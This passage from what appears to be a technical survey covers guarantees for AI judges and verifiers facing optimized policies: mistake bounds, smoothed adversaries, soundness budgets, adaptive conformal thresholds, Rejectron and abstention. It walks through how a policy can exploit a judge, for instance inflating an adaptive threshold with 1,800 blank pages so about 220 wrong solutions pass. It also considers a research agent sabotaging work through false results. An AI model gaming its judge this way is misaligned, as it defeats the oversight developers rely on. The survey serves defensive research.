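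For text, a developer can more easily bound how often an update changes the output than how large the change is, so the analysis returns to divergence bounds. If an update has a KL divergence of 0.01 nats per complete output, an error rate of 0.1% can rise to at most 0.8%. After three such updates, the bound is nearly 5% unless the developer remeasures the error rate with true labels after each one.

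## Guarantees for arbitrary sequences of inputs

If a developer remeasures a judge's error rate after every policy update, each measurement is valid only until the next update. Online learning theory avoids this problem because it assumes nothing about the distribution of inputs, which may come in any order and from any source, including a policy in training. The judge keeps learning from true labels while it is in use. The guarantees limit the number of errors over the whole sequence, not the chance of an error on the next input.

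### Mistake bounds and the Littlestone dimension

In each round, the tutoring service's policy submits a solution, the judge gives a verdict, and a teacher reveals the correct verdict. The judge may then change before the next round. The policy can know everything about the judge and choose its solution accordingly. A mistake bound is a limit on the judge's total number of mistakes that holds for every sequence of solutions, however long.

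A simple method achieves such a bound if a known class H contains a perfect judge, which the PAC bound for verifiers also assumed. For each solution, the method takes a majority vote among the candidates in H that have matched all of the teacher's marks so far. Whenever the majority is wrong, the teacher's mark rules out at least half of the remaining candidates. The perfect judge is never ruled out, so the method makes at most log₂|H| mistakes, no matter how the policy picks its solutions. For 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, that is at most 100 mistakes.

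If the judge that errs on one string in 10¹² is frozen, a policy that has found the string passes every time. A judge that learns online accepts the string only once, because it then receives the teacher's mark and never accepts the string again.

Neural networks are too numerous to poll, and for those with a billion 16-bit parameters even the theoretical limit would be 16 billion mistakes.

Other methods sometimes guarantee fewer mistakes than majority voting. The lowest possible mistake bound for a class is its Littlestone dimension. An adversary can use a branching tree of inputs to force mistakes. She presents the input at the root, declares the judge's verdict wrong whatever it is, and follows the branch for the opposite verdict to the next input. She can continue as long as some candidate in H agrees with all the labels she has declared. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the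 deepest complete tree in which every path has such a candidate. The adversary can force that many mistakes on any deterministic judge, and an algorithm by Nick Littlestone never makes more. A class is learnable online if and only if this dimension is finite (Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy, 2025, *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification*).

### The threshold game

Even a simple class can have an infinite Littlestone dimension. Suppose teachers accept a numerical answer if its relative error is at most some tolerance θ between 0 and 1, and the judge has to learn θ. The class of these rules has VC dimension 1, because no tolerance accepts the larger of two errors and rejects the smaller.

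Learning θ from independent draws is easy. Suppose a judge accepts any answer whose error is no larger than the largest error the teachers accepted. After 3,000 labelled answers, this judge is wrong on at most 0.1% of D, with 95% confidence.

Now let an adversary choose the answers.

1. She submits an answer with an error of 0.5. The judge accepts it and the teacher rejects it, so θ is below 0.5.
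2. She submits an error of 0.25. The judge rejects it and the teacher accepts it, so θ is at least 0.25.
3. She submits 0.375, the midpoint of the remaining interval, and continues in the same way.

Either label is always consistent with some tolerance in the interval, so the judge can be wrong every time. After 20 rounds the interval is about a millionth wide and the judge has made 20 mistakes. The teachers can mark honestly throughout, because an adversary who can predict a deterministic judge's verdicts can work out beforehand a tolerance for which honest marks produce this sequence. A judge that guesses at random still errs half the time on average.

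The adversary needs ever greater precision, but real systems have limited precision. With 32-bit numbers, the game ends after 32 mistakes. The infinite dimension of thresholds is therefore partly an artefact of using real numbers, although rules with many parameters can still have an enormous dimension at finite precision.

### Adversaries with limited precision

Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2020), in *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning*, directly limit how precisely the adversary can choose inputs. In each round, she can use all the earlier inputs and verdicts to pick a distribution, and the next input is drawn from it at random. The distribution must be σ-smooth, meaning it makes no set of inputs more than 1/σ times as likely as the uniform distribution does. Later work allows any known base distribution in place of the uniform one, so 1/σ plays the same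 role as the cap M on the density ratio.

In the threshold game with σ = 0.01, the adversary can place every answer in the uncertain interval while the interval is wider than 0.01. Once the interval shrinks to 0.0001, at most 1% of her answers can land in it, so she can no longer force a mistake in every round.

The general result is about regret, which is the judge's number of mistakes minus the number that the best fixed rule in the class would have made on the same inputs. It doesn't require a perfect rule. For a class with VC dimension d and T rounds, Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, prove that some algorithm keeps the expected regret to the order of

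√( T·d·ln(T/(dσ)) ) + d·ln(T/(dσ)),

up to further logarithmic factors. They also show that for some classes no algorithm can do much better. Against an unrestricted adversary, the Littlestone dimension takes the place of d.

With d = 100, a million rounds and σ = 1/1,000, the formula gives a regret of about 42,000, or 4% of the rounds, ignoring constants. If the permitted density ratio rises from a thousand to a million, the regret rises only to about 50,000, whereas the bound M·ε for a frozen judge would grow a thousandfold. The density ratio matters much less when the judge learns from its errors, because a policy can't exploit the same error for long.

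The main difficulty in the proof is that an adaptive adversary can make each input depend on earlier ones, while the usual VC dimension arguments require independence. Haghtalab and colleagues solve this by treating the adversary's inputs as part of a larger set of independent draws. In each round, they draw k points from the uniform distribution and keep each with probability σ times the ratio of the adversary's density to the uniform density at that point. Any point kept is a draw from the adversary's distribution. With σ = 0.01 and k = 2,000, the chance that some round in a million keeps no point is about 0.2%. Otherwise, all million inputs lie among two billion independent draws. If the inputs fell unusually often into some rare set fixed in advance, the independent draws would too, and standard bounds for independent samples limit the probability of that.

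The guarantee has two practical weaknesses. The algorithm runs on a finite set of rules that approximates the whole class, and this set can grow exponentially with d. Regret also compares the judge only with the best fixed rule, so if a policy finds outputs that every rule in the class gets wrong, the judge can have low regret and still be wrong most of the time.

Other ways of relaxing the worst case fit an optimized policy less well. Montasser and colleagues allow any sequence but compare the judge with rules that must stay correct when an input changes slightly. For text, a slight change can turn a correct solution into a wrong one. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) shows that a finite VC dimension is enough for inputs that depend on one another arbitrarily if the learner can sample from a simulator of the process. But in that model all the inputs are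 drawn before the game begins, so none can be chosen in response to the judge.

### Online judging with a soundness budget

In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) apply online learning to the retry loop, for which their 2025 theorem for simple verifiers gave no guarantee. In each round, the judge receives a problem with a reasoning trace and either names the first faulty step or declares every step sound. An expert then gives the correct verdict. The judge makes a soundness mistake if it names a step too late or misses the fault altogether, and a completeness mistake if it names a step too early. As before, the class H must contain a perfect judge.

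Majority voting makes at most log₂|H| mistakes in this setting too, but all of them could be soundness mistakes. A judge that must never make a soundness mistake can accept a step only if every remaining candidate accepts it. A false reject may then eliminate only one candidate, so in the worst case the judge makes |H| − 1 mistakes. For 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, this raises the maximum number of mistakes from 100 to more than 10³⁰.

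Balcan and colleagues therefore give the judge a soundness budget k, the number of soundness mistakes it may make over the whole sequence, and ask how few mistakes it can make in total. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 possible steps is faulty, and each of the 1,000 candidates rejects a different step. With a budget of zero, the judge has to reject every step it hasn't yet seen an expert approve, and it can make up to 999 completeness mistakes before it identifies the faulty one. With a budget of one, it can accept everything until the faulty step turns up, and it makes one mistake in total.

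The soundness-completeness Littlestone dimension extends this calculation to any class. Each branch of the adversary's tree now stands for one type of mistake. If the judge accepts a step, the adversary declares it faulty and follows the soundness branch, and if the judge rejects it, the adversary declares it correct and follows the completeness branch. For a budget of k soundness mistakes, the dimension is the largest m for which some tree has at least m mistakes on every path with at most k soundness branches. Balcan and colleagues prove that m is exactly the worst-case total number of mistakes for the best deterministic judge with that budget.

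In the example, the adversary's tree is a chain in which she presents a new step each time. Accepting a step ends the game because only one candidate then remains, while rejecting it leads to the next step. The only path without a soundness mistake has 999 rejections, so the dimension is 999 for k = 0. For k = 1, the path that ends with the first acceptance also counts, and the dimension falls to 1.

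For any class of 1,000 candidates, a formula in *Verify to Amplify* gives these upper limits:

| Soundness mistakes allowed | Limit on total mistakes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999 |
| 1 | 44 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 8 or more | 9 |

How much a budget helps depends on the class. For puzzles in which the judge has to learn the permitted moves, it can be perfectly sound without making more mistakes in total, by accepting only moves it already knows are allowed. For another class, built from subspaces of a d-dimensional space, the number of mistakes has no finite limit unless the budget is at least d − 1.

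A developer who knows what each kind of mistake costs can minimize the total cost instead. In the example with 1,000 steps, the lowest achievable worst-case cost is the cost of one false accept or 999 false rejects, whichever is less. At the prices in Seldin's fire-alarm example, the 999 false rejects are cheaper, since they cost 1,998,000 kroner and one false accept costs 3,000,000.

### Using the judge to strengthen a weak policy

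A judge trained in this way can greatly improve a policy that is rarely right. Balcan and colleagues call a policy α-good on a problem if, after any correct beginning, it proposes a correct next step with probability at least α. With α = 10% and 20 steps, the policy alone may complete a correct solution only once in 10²⁰ attempts. In the improved system, the policy proposes steps until the judge accepts one, then moves on to the next. With a perfect judge, 60 proposals per step, or 1,200 in all, are enough to finish with 95% probability. Several policies can also work together if at least one is good enough at each step.

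To train the judge, the developer runs this loop on sample problems with the current judge. An expert marks the proposals, and the judge learns from its first mistake on each problem. The traces depend on the judge's own verdicts, but the mistake bound still applies because it holds for any sequence. The developer then runs every saved version of the judge through the loop on fresh problems and keeps one with few errors. This final test therefore measures the judge on the kind of traces the loop produces.

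Suppose the learning method makes at most Mₛ soundness mistakes and M꜀ completeness mistakes. For a chosen ε and with probability at least 1 − δ, the finished system gives an incorrect trace on at most

ε·Mₛ / (Mₛ + M꜀)

of problems. It answers "I don't know" on at most ε + δ of them, plus the share on which the policy is not α-good. With Mₛ = 1, M꜀ = 99 and ε = 10%, it gives an incorrect trace on at most 0.1% of problems.

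With these numbers and δ = 5%, the first training sample contains about 8,000 problems. An expert who labeled up to 1,200 proposals for each would give up to 9.6 million labels. When each problem has only a few correct solutions and the developer has them all, a program can label the proposals by checking whether each proposed step continues one of those solutions.

The guarantee for the finished system assumes a fixed distribution of problems. The policy may react to the judge's verdicts within a problem, but it must start each new problem with no memory of earlier ones. The theorem therefore covers a policy that retries the same problem, but not one that is changed by training between problems. For a policy that changes this way, the mistake bound still holds while the judge keeps learning, but the error rate measured for a frozen judge does not apply.

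### Why recorded interactions are not enough

The idea of training a learner on situations its own behaviour creates comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns by copying an expert. Recordings of a good driver rarely show a car close to the edge of the road, so a program that learns to drive from them may not learn how to recover from its own small errors. DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", lets the learner drive, asks the expert what it should have done in each situation, adds the answers to the data, and retrains on everything collected so far. Ross and colleagues introduced the method in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) and tested it on a racing game and Super Mario Bros. Its guarantee comes from online learning, and *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that any learning method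 whose average regret goes to zero can replace retraining on all the data.

A developer might prefer to train a judge on recorded interactions between the policy and an expert judge, because she can collect them once and reuse them. Balcan and colleagues prove that training this way can increase the rate of soundness errors by a factor proportional to the VC dimension. Their counterexample has a small group of steps, many of them faulty, and a very large group with exactly one faulty step. The policy mostly proposes steps from the large group, but once the judge has rejected a correct step, the policy often proposes the faulty step from that group.

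The expert never rejects a correct step, so the failure mode never appears in the recordings. The recordings are also missing most of the small group and, almost certainly, the faulty step from the large group. If a judge trained on them rejects the unseen steps in the large group, it rejects a large share of correct work. If it accepts them, it also accepts the faulty one. It then has no safe way to treat unseen steps from the small group, because accepting them lets faulty ones through and rejecting them sometimes means rejecting a correct step, which triggers the failure mode.

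With m recordings and VC dimension d, the soundness error is therefore at least of order d/m, unless the judge rejects a constant share of correct steps. A judge trained interactively accepts the faulty step from the large group once, learns its label, and achieves a soundness error of order 1/m, up to logarithmic factors. For d = 100 and m = 10,000, the two errors are roughly 1% and 0.01%, ignoring constants.

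The interactive judge's completeness error is still of order d/m, so its total error need not be lower than that of a judge trained on recordings. Balcan and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues that, under suitable assumptions, training on recordings can match interactive training on total error. Interaction has a clear advantage here only because false accepts matter more than false rejects. The policy in the counterexample is artificial, but any policy that revises its work after a rejection will behave differently if the judge rejects correct steps.

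### Adjusting the threshold after each error

The bounds above all depend on a class of candidate judges. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) bounds the long-run error rate for any scoring model and any sequence of data. The paper describes its method for prediction sets, but the same method can also control a judge's false accepts.

The judge starts with the scores of some known wrong solutions and accepts a new solution if it scores above all but the top share αₜ of them. After each further wrong solution, the judge changes this share:

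αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the target rate of false accepts, γ is the step size, and errₜ is 1 if the judge accepted the wrong solution and 0 if it rejected it. With α = 10% and γ = 0.005, the value used in the paper's experiments, a false accept lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which makes the judge stricter, and a correct rejection raises it by 0.0005.

After T rounds, the share of errors differs from α by at most

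( max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ ) / (γT).

The proof is short. If αₜ falls below 0, the judge accepts nothing, so it can't make a false accept and αₜ next increases. If αₜ rises above 1, the judge accepts everything, and αₜ next decreases. So αₜ stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Its net change equals γ times the difference between αT and the number of errors, so that difference is bounded.

If α₁ starts at 10%, the number of errors always stays within 181 of a tenth of the rounds, no matter who chooses the inputs. The error rate can therefore differ from 10% by up to 18 percentage points after 1,000 rounds, which is practically no guarantee. The maximum difference falls to 1.8 points after 10,000 rounds and 0.18 after 100,000.

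Gibbs and Candès tested the method on predictions of stock-market volatility. They showed results for four of the twelve stocks they examined, which they chose because a fixed threshold clearly failed on them. One was Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method stayed close to its 90% target for all twelve stocks.

A method can meet such a bound without learning anything. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes one that ignores the data and outputs the largest possible prediction set 90% of the time and the smallest 10% of the time. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) uses a similar rule, alternating between infinite and empty sets, as a baseline with perfect validity and no practical use. The equivalent judge rejects everything until it has rejected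 nine wrong solutions, then accepts everything until it has accepted one wrong solution, and starts again. Its false-accept rate is 10%, but its verdict on a solution doesn't depend on that solution.

A policy can also exploit the adjustments. Suppose it submits 1,800 blank pages, which score below all the known wrong solutions. The judge correctly rejects them, and αₜ climbs from 0.1 to 1, where almost anything passes. The policy then submits its highest-scoring wrong solutions, and about 220 pass in a row before the judge starts rejecting them again. The error rate over all the rounds is 11%, well within the bound. A follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), gives bounds for shorter stretches. These bounds depend on how much the ideal setting moves during the stretch, so they offer little protection just after an abrupt change like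 this one.

Enforcing the long-run average error rate too tightly makes the threshold less accurate even when nobody chooses the inputs. If a judge had exactly a 10% chance of error in each of a million independent rounds, its error count would typically differ from 100,000 by about 300. Adaptive conformal inference must keep that difference within 181, so it has to move away from the correct threshold to offset chance variation. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, show that this problem appears when the permitted deviation of the average over T rounds shrinks faster than 1/√T. For looser requirements, they construct a method that protects the long-run average on every sequence and, on independent data, matches split conformal prediction's accuracy in each round up to a constant factor.

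### What an average over time is worth

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour over a long period counts. The period has to be much longer than the time needed to collect new data and retrain the system. The tutoring service is roughly low-stakes. If its judge makes 100 mistakes over a million solutions, 0.01% of students' solutions are affected, and the service can send corrections. In low-stakes situations, a mistake bound gives a developer most of the information they need.

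Buhl and colleagues rely on similar reasoning in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Here the system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. Developers train the agent through debate, in which two copies of a model argue and a simulated human judge picks the winner. The safety case makes four claims:

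1. Training has made the agent good at debate.
2. An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps it honest.
4. The deployment can tolerate some errors.

The third claim serves as an online guarantee, since training is supposed to correct new kinds of dishonesty as they appear. The fourth is needed because some dishonest outputs will occur before training corrects them. For particularly high-stakes outputs, the sketch adds a separate check, such as several further rounds of debate.

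In this argument, the training signal comes from the simulated judge's verdicts, whereas the mistake bounds assume a true label for every output. If a false argument reliably persuades that judge, continued training will reinforce it, so the third claim depends on the second.

Getting true labels takes a lot of marking, because a mistake bound limits only the judge's mistakes and the teachers have to mark its correct verdicts too. If they mark a random 1% of solutions, the judge learns from one mistake in a hundred on average, and a bound of 100 mistakes becomes an expected total of up to 10,000. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) studies a strict version of this trade-off between labels and mistakes. In each round, the learner either outputs a prediction set, without ever finding out whether the set was right, or asks for the true label. The aim is to control both the error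 rate and the number of requests on any data stream.

Delayed labels can also lead to more mistakes. The standard protocol provides each label before the next input arrives. If teachers' marks arrive 1,000 solutions late, a policy that has found a false accept can repeat it about 1,000 times before the judge changes. A deployed agent that acts much faster than people can check its work could repeat a false accept many times during even a short delay.

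Some errors leave no opportunity to learn from them. Suppose a judge decides which commands an agent may run on a company's servers, and one command would delete the only copy of the company's records. Even if the judge is guaranteed to make at most one soundness mistake in a million commands, that mistake could be approving the deletion. Averaging the loss over a million commands doesn't reduce the total damage. A policy optimized against the judge may also be most likely to cause the mistake where the reward is highest.

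For decisions like this, the developer needs a soundness budget of zero, however many false rejects that causes. Even a budget of zero protects the records only if H contains a perfect judge.

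## Judges that reject whatever their training data leave undecided

With a soundness budget of zero, an online judge may accept a step only if every remaining candidate accepts it. A developer can apply the same rule to a judge that stops learning after training. She starts with a class H of candidate judges and removes every candidate that disagrees with any of the teachers' marks. The finished judge accepts an output if all the remaining candidates accept it and rejects it otherwise.

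Suppose that the teachers' marks are correct and that H contains a perfect judge, an assumption that learning theorists call realizability. The marks then never rule out the perfect judge, so the finished judge accepts only outputs that the perfect judge also accepts. This holds whether the outputs come from D, from a policy trained against the judge, or from someone who has read the judge's parameters. A policy that looks for outputs on which the surviving candidates disagree gets only rejections. D matters only for estimating how many right outputs the judge rejects.

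### A threshold on a line

In the threshold game, the judge had to learn θ, the largest numerical error that teachers tolerate, and an adversary could force a mistake in every round. Suppose teachers have so far accepted errors as large as 3% and rejected errors as small as 5%. Every tolerance from 3% up to 5% is consistent with their marks.

An ordinary learner might set the threshold at 4%. If the true tolerance θ is 3.5%, a policy can give every answer an error of 3.9% and pass every time. The unanimous judge accepts only answers with errors up to 3%, because θ could still be exactly 3%, so it never accepts a wrong answer. After 3,000 labelled answers, this judge was wrong on at most 0.1% of D with 95% confidence, and all of those errors are false rejects.

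The 0.1% applies only to D. If training moves the policy to answers with an error of 3.2%, the judge rejects every one, even though they are all right.

### Trustable verifiers

Balcan and colleagues develop a guarantee for step-by-step reasoning that holds against adaptive traces. Their simple verifiers are right about most traces drawn from a distribution D. For their trustable verifiers, D is a distribution over problems alone. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample, a trustable verifier accepts every correct trace and rejects every faulty one on all but a share ε of the problems drawn from D. This holds regardless of who wrote the trace, how many attempts came before it, or whether its author knew the verifier's parameters.

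Training requires a gold-standard reasoner, which produces only correct traces. In the easier case, each problem has only a few correct traces and the reasoner lists them all. A constraint solver with a fixed rule for choosing which case to try next is an example, because it produces one trace per problem.

A program then generates the faulty examples by following each correct trace and, at every point, adding each possible next step that doesn't continue any correct trace. With one correct trace of 20 steps and 1,000 possible steps at each point, this gives 20 × 999 = 19,980 faulty openings.

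A verifier that rejects all 19,980 of these openings also rejects all of the roughly 10⁶⁰ faulty traces for the problem. Every faulty trace has a first step where it departs from every correct trace. Because the verifier checks one step at a time, it must accept or reject one of these openings at that step.

The developer can therefore determine, for each sampled problem, whether a candidate is right about every possible trace. The rest of the proof is the same as for simple verifiers, with problems in place of traces, and gives the same sample size. For 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, about 7,200 problems are enough. A class with finite VC dimension also works, and the sample size then grows with that dimension and with the logarithm of the number of openings.

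The same construction strengthens a held-out test. Suppose a finished verifier makes no mistake on any correct trace or faulty opening for 3,000 fresh problems. Then, by the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of problems from D have any faulty trace that the verifier accepts. This bound holds even if H contains no perfect verifier.

But the construction works poorly for free text. If a step is a sentence of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible steps, too many to list. If a step is a single token, a 500-token solution has about 25 million faulty openings, which a program could generate. However, "correct" here means "on the gold standard's list", so a student's solution that differs from the listed one by a harmless word would count as faulty. If the verifier has to stop a trace at the first departure from the list, it also rejects valid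 steps that lead nowhere. Balcan and colleagues define a weaker version that has to reject faulty traces only once they are complete.

### When problems have many correct solutions

For most algebra problems, nobody can list every correct solution, but a teacher can write one. Balcan and colleagues model this as a random correct trace for each sampled problem. The developer can no longer generate faulty examples, because a departure from the teacher's solution may begin another correct one.

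Their algorithm uses the unanimity rule. It keeps every candidate that accepts all the sampled traces and accepts a new trace only if all of these candidates do. It never accepts a faulty trace, but it may reject correct ones. The aim is to accept at least a share 1 − η of the correct traces on all but a share ε of problems. The number of sampled traces that suffices is

m = ( |H|·ln 2 + ln(1/δ) ) / (ηε).

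The sample size now grows with |H| instead of its logarithm, because a unanimous judge wrongly rejects a trace if any surviving candidate does, whereas an ordinary learner needs only one good survivor. A thousand survivors that each reject a different 0.1% of correct traces would together reject all of them. The proof therefore has to consider sets of candidates. If the members of a set together reject at least a share r of correct traces, the whole set survives m samples with probability at most (1 − r)ᵐ. There are 2^|H| sets of candidates, so the union bound contributes |H|·ln 2.

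For 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, |H| is about 10³⁰, whereas 7,200 problems sufficed when the reasoner could list every correct trace. Dividing |H| by ηε raises the figure to nearly 10³³ for η = 10% and ε = 1%.

No algorithm can avoid this growth for every class. Suppose all possible traces fall into 1,000 groups of equal size, each candidate rejects one group, and one unknown group is faulty. After 250 sampled traces, at least 750 groups remain unseen. A verifier that accepts half of the correct traces must accept about 250 of these unseen groups, so it accepts the faulty one with probability at least about one third.

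An important exception is when the class H is intersection-closed, meaning that for any two of its members, it also contains the judge that accepts exactly what both accept. The unanimous judge is then a member of H, and the union bound needs to cover only single candidates. Suppose a proof may use any of 100 axioms, of which an unknown subset is valid, and each candidate allows a different subset. There are again 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, but about 72,000 correct traces are enough for η = 10% and ε = 1%. The judge accepts a trace if all its axioms have appeared in earlier correct traces. Judges that accept numerical errors up to a set tolerance also form an intersection-closed class, since the judge that accepts exactly what two of them both accept uses the smaller tolerance.

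Both versions assume that problems are drawn from D, but the assumption matters more for the first. A verifier trained on complete lists of solutions may accept faulty traces on a share ε of problems. If the policy also picks the problems, it can pick from that share every time, and the false-accept rate can reach 100%. The unanimous verifier accepts no faulty trace on any problem, so its false-accept rate stays at zero even then, though the policy could still pick problems on which it rejects every correct trace. If a service's policy writes both the exercises and the solutions, the service therefore needs the unanimous version or an independent source of exercises.

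### PQ learning

Rejecting everything undecided can be far too cautious. Suppose the policy's solutions fall into a million equally common types, exactly one of which is wrong, and each candidate rejects a different type. After 3,000 right solutions, about 99.7% of the types are still undecided, so the unanimous judge rejects about 99.7% of new solutions from D, even though any single surviving candidate is wrong about at most two of the million types. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, note that abstaining wherever the training data leave the label open can mean abstaining on every input, even if the distribution hasn't changed.

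Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, avoid this by allowing a few errors and looking at the new inputs before deciding what to reject. Their framework is called PQ learning, after the training distribution P (here D) and the new distribution Q. It assumes that some member of H labels both distributions perfectly. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a judge h that fits all n labelled examples from D.
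2. Collect n new outputs without labels.
3. Search H for a candidate that agrees with h on every labelled example but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the new outputs, counting only those not yet rejected.
4. If there is such a candidate, reject every output on which it disagrees with h, and return to step 3. Otherwise stop, and use h's verdicts on all remaining outputs.

Suppose a policy has found one undecided type that h accepts and submits nothing else. The candidate that rejects this type fits all the labelled examples and disagrees with h on the entire batch, so Rejectron rejects the type. If the policy's outputs are still spread over a million types, no candidate disagrees with h on more than a few of them, and Rejectron keeps h's verdict on nearly all the outputs. The labelled data are the same in both cases, so Rejectron can distinguish them only by using the unlabelled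 outputs. If a judge fixes its rejections in advance and accepts even one wrong output, it can't stop a policy from repeating that output.

The error bound holds because Rejectron cannot stop while h is wrong on more than a share ε of the outputs not yet rejected. The perfect judge agrees with h on every labelled example, so the search could still pick it as the next candidate. Each round rejects more than a share ε of the batch, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. Rejectron never rejects a labelled example and uses few candidates to define the rejected region, so a generalization bound implies that this region also contains few fresh draws from D.

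The guarantee allows the adversary to know h, the labelled examples and the algorithm when it chooses the batch. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of the batch that the judge gets wrong and the share of fresh draws from D that it rejects are both at most

√( (2d/n)·log₂(2n) ) + log₂(1/δ)/n,

where d is the VC dimension of H. With d = 10, and a million labelled and a million new outputs, this is about 2%.

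The proof of the error bound uses no probability, so the developer can reuse the same labelled examples for every batch a changing policy produces. But she has to rerun the search for each batch and withhold verdicts until the batch is complete, because a rule computed from earlier outputs doesn't protect her against a policy trained with access to it.

The 2% is also a share of the whole batch, so if Rejectron rejects 90% of it, up to a fifth of the remaining outputs may have the wrong verdict.

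There is no comparable limit on how much of the batch Rejectron rejects. Goldwasser and colleagues can only bound this share by the rejection rate on D plus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any set of outputs. They can also bound the rejected outputs that are at most ten times as likely under the batch's distribution as under D. These make up a share of the batch that is at most ten times the rejection rate on D. Both bounds become useless when the policy has changed a lot. If every solution now opens with a harmless greeting that was once rare, the total variation distance is close to 1, and Rejectron may reject every solution.

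The error falls only as √(d/n), compared with roughly d/n when the distribution stays the same, so halving the bound takes about four times as many labelled and unlabelled outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this slower rate is unavoidable in their framework. Kalai and Kanade recover the faster rate by assigning each abstention a fixed loss α, where an error has a loss of 1. Their method chooses abstentions that minimize the largest loss possible under any of the remaining candidates. Its expected loss is at most α times the total variation distance, plus a term of order d·log(n)/n.

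Step 3 may also be hard to compute. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) reports that earlier PQ algorithms rely on searches that are intractable in general, even for judges that draw one flat boundary through the input space. The paper gives efficient algorithms for several simple classes when the training inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian. Large neural networks create a different problem, because they can probably fit all the labelled examples and still disagree with h on almost any batch, in which case Rejectron would reject everything.

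Goldwasser and colleagues tested a variant on handwritten letters. In one test, an adversary found letters that a trained classifier got wrong and repeated them many times. In another, the classifier was trained only on lower-case letters, and the new inputs included capitals. The simplest version of the method kept accuracy high and rejected mostly the adversarial letters or the capitals. These experiments show that the idea can work on images, but they didn't test it against a policy that learns to get past the rejections.

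*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to tasks with many steps. A policy trained on an expert's demonstrations acts only while a small set of "validator" policies, which also fit the demonstrations, agrees with it. A rank argument like the one behind conformal prediction shows that the number of validators doesn't depend on the length of the task. If K validators and one rival are drawn independently from the same source, the probability that the rival disagrees with the policy strictly before every validator does is at most 1/(K + 1). A game-theoretic argument turns this into a guarantee against every rival, including the true expert. The method needs unlabelled recordings of the expert in the new environment, which a developer may not have when the policy is attempting something new.

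### Abstaining in a stream of inputs

Rejectron needs a whole batch at once, but a judge in use often has to decide about each output as it arrives. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a stream in which each input is either a fresh draw from D or chosen by an adversary. The judge accepts, rejects or abstains, and then receives the true label, but not whether the input came from the adversary. Every wrong verdict counts against the judge, and so does every abstention on an input from D, but there is no penalty for abstaining on the adversary's inputs.

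Abstaining removes the adversary's advantage in the threshold game. The judge abstains whenever an answer's error lies between the largest that teachers have accepted and the smallest they have rejected, so it never gives a wrong verdict. A draw from D falls in this interval only if it is closer to θ than every earlier draw on its side, which has probability at most 2/s for the s-th draw. Over a million draws, the expected number of wrongful abstentions is below 30. The adversary's inputs cannot increase this number, because each true label either narrows the interval or leaves it unchanged.

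For a general class of VC dimension d, a judge that abstained on every undecided input would abstain too often, as the example with a million types shows. The algorithm therefore estimates how many candidates an error would eliminate, and it gives a verdict when that number is large and abstains when it is small. If D is known, the total of wrong verdicts and wrongful abstentions over T rounds is of order d²·log T, no matter how many inputs the adversary adds. A developer with access to the reference policy comes close to knowing D, because she can draw as many unlabelled outputs from D as she likes.

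Without knowledge of D, the judge has to trade errors against abstentions. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, give an algorithm with a setting α between 0 and 1/3. It makes at most on the order of T^(3α) errors and d²·T^(1−α) wrongful abstentions. For a million rounds, ignoring d², constants and logarithms, these are:

| α | Errors | Wrongful abstentions |
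|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 1/6 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 1/4 | 32,000 | 32,000 |

They also prove that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable. For one class of VC dimension 1 and any α between 0 and 1, every judge faces some adversary that causes at least T^α/32 expected errors or T^(1−α)/2 expected wrongful abstentions. With α = 0, this means that a judge with fewer than 1/32 expected errors over the whole stream may have to abstain wrongly in half of all rounds.

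The table applies to adversaries that fix their inputs in advance, but a policy that learns from the judge's verdicts is adaptive. Yu and Blanchard prove similar bounds against adaptive adversaries for classes with extra structure, such as linear classifiers. It is not known whether any method achieves these bounds for every class of finite VC dimension. The result of Goel and colleagues covers adaptive adversaries when the judge knows D.

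Leaving abstention on the adversary's inputs unpenalized has the same drawback as in PQ learning. If an optimized policy writes every input in the stream, a judge that always abstains makes no errors but never accepts a solution.

### A judge between an honest and a deceptive prover

A judge can also learn what to leave undecided by facing an opponent during training. In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) train a classifier called Arthur that receives only a small part of each input, such as a patch of an image. One selector, Merlin, picks patches to help Arthur find the right class, and another, Morgana, picks patches to make it choose the wrong one. Arthur isn't told which selector picked the patch and may answer "Don't know".

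Suppose the classes are boats and islands, and every image contains sea and sky. Merlin and Arthur could agree on a code in which Merlin shows sea for a boat and sky for an island. Arthur would always be right, although neither patch is evidence of the class. Morgana breaks the code by showing him sky from a boat image. Arthur's only safe response is to abstain on both patches, so Merlin has to find patches that occur in only one class.

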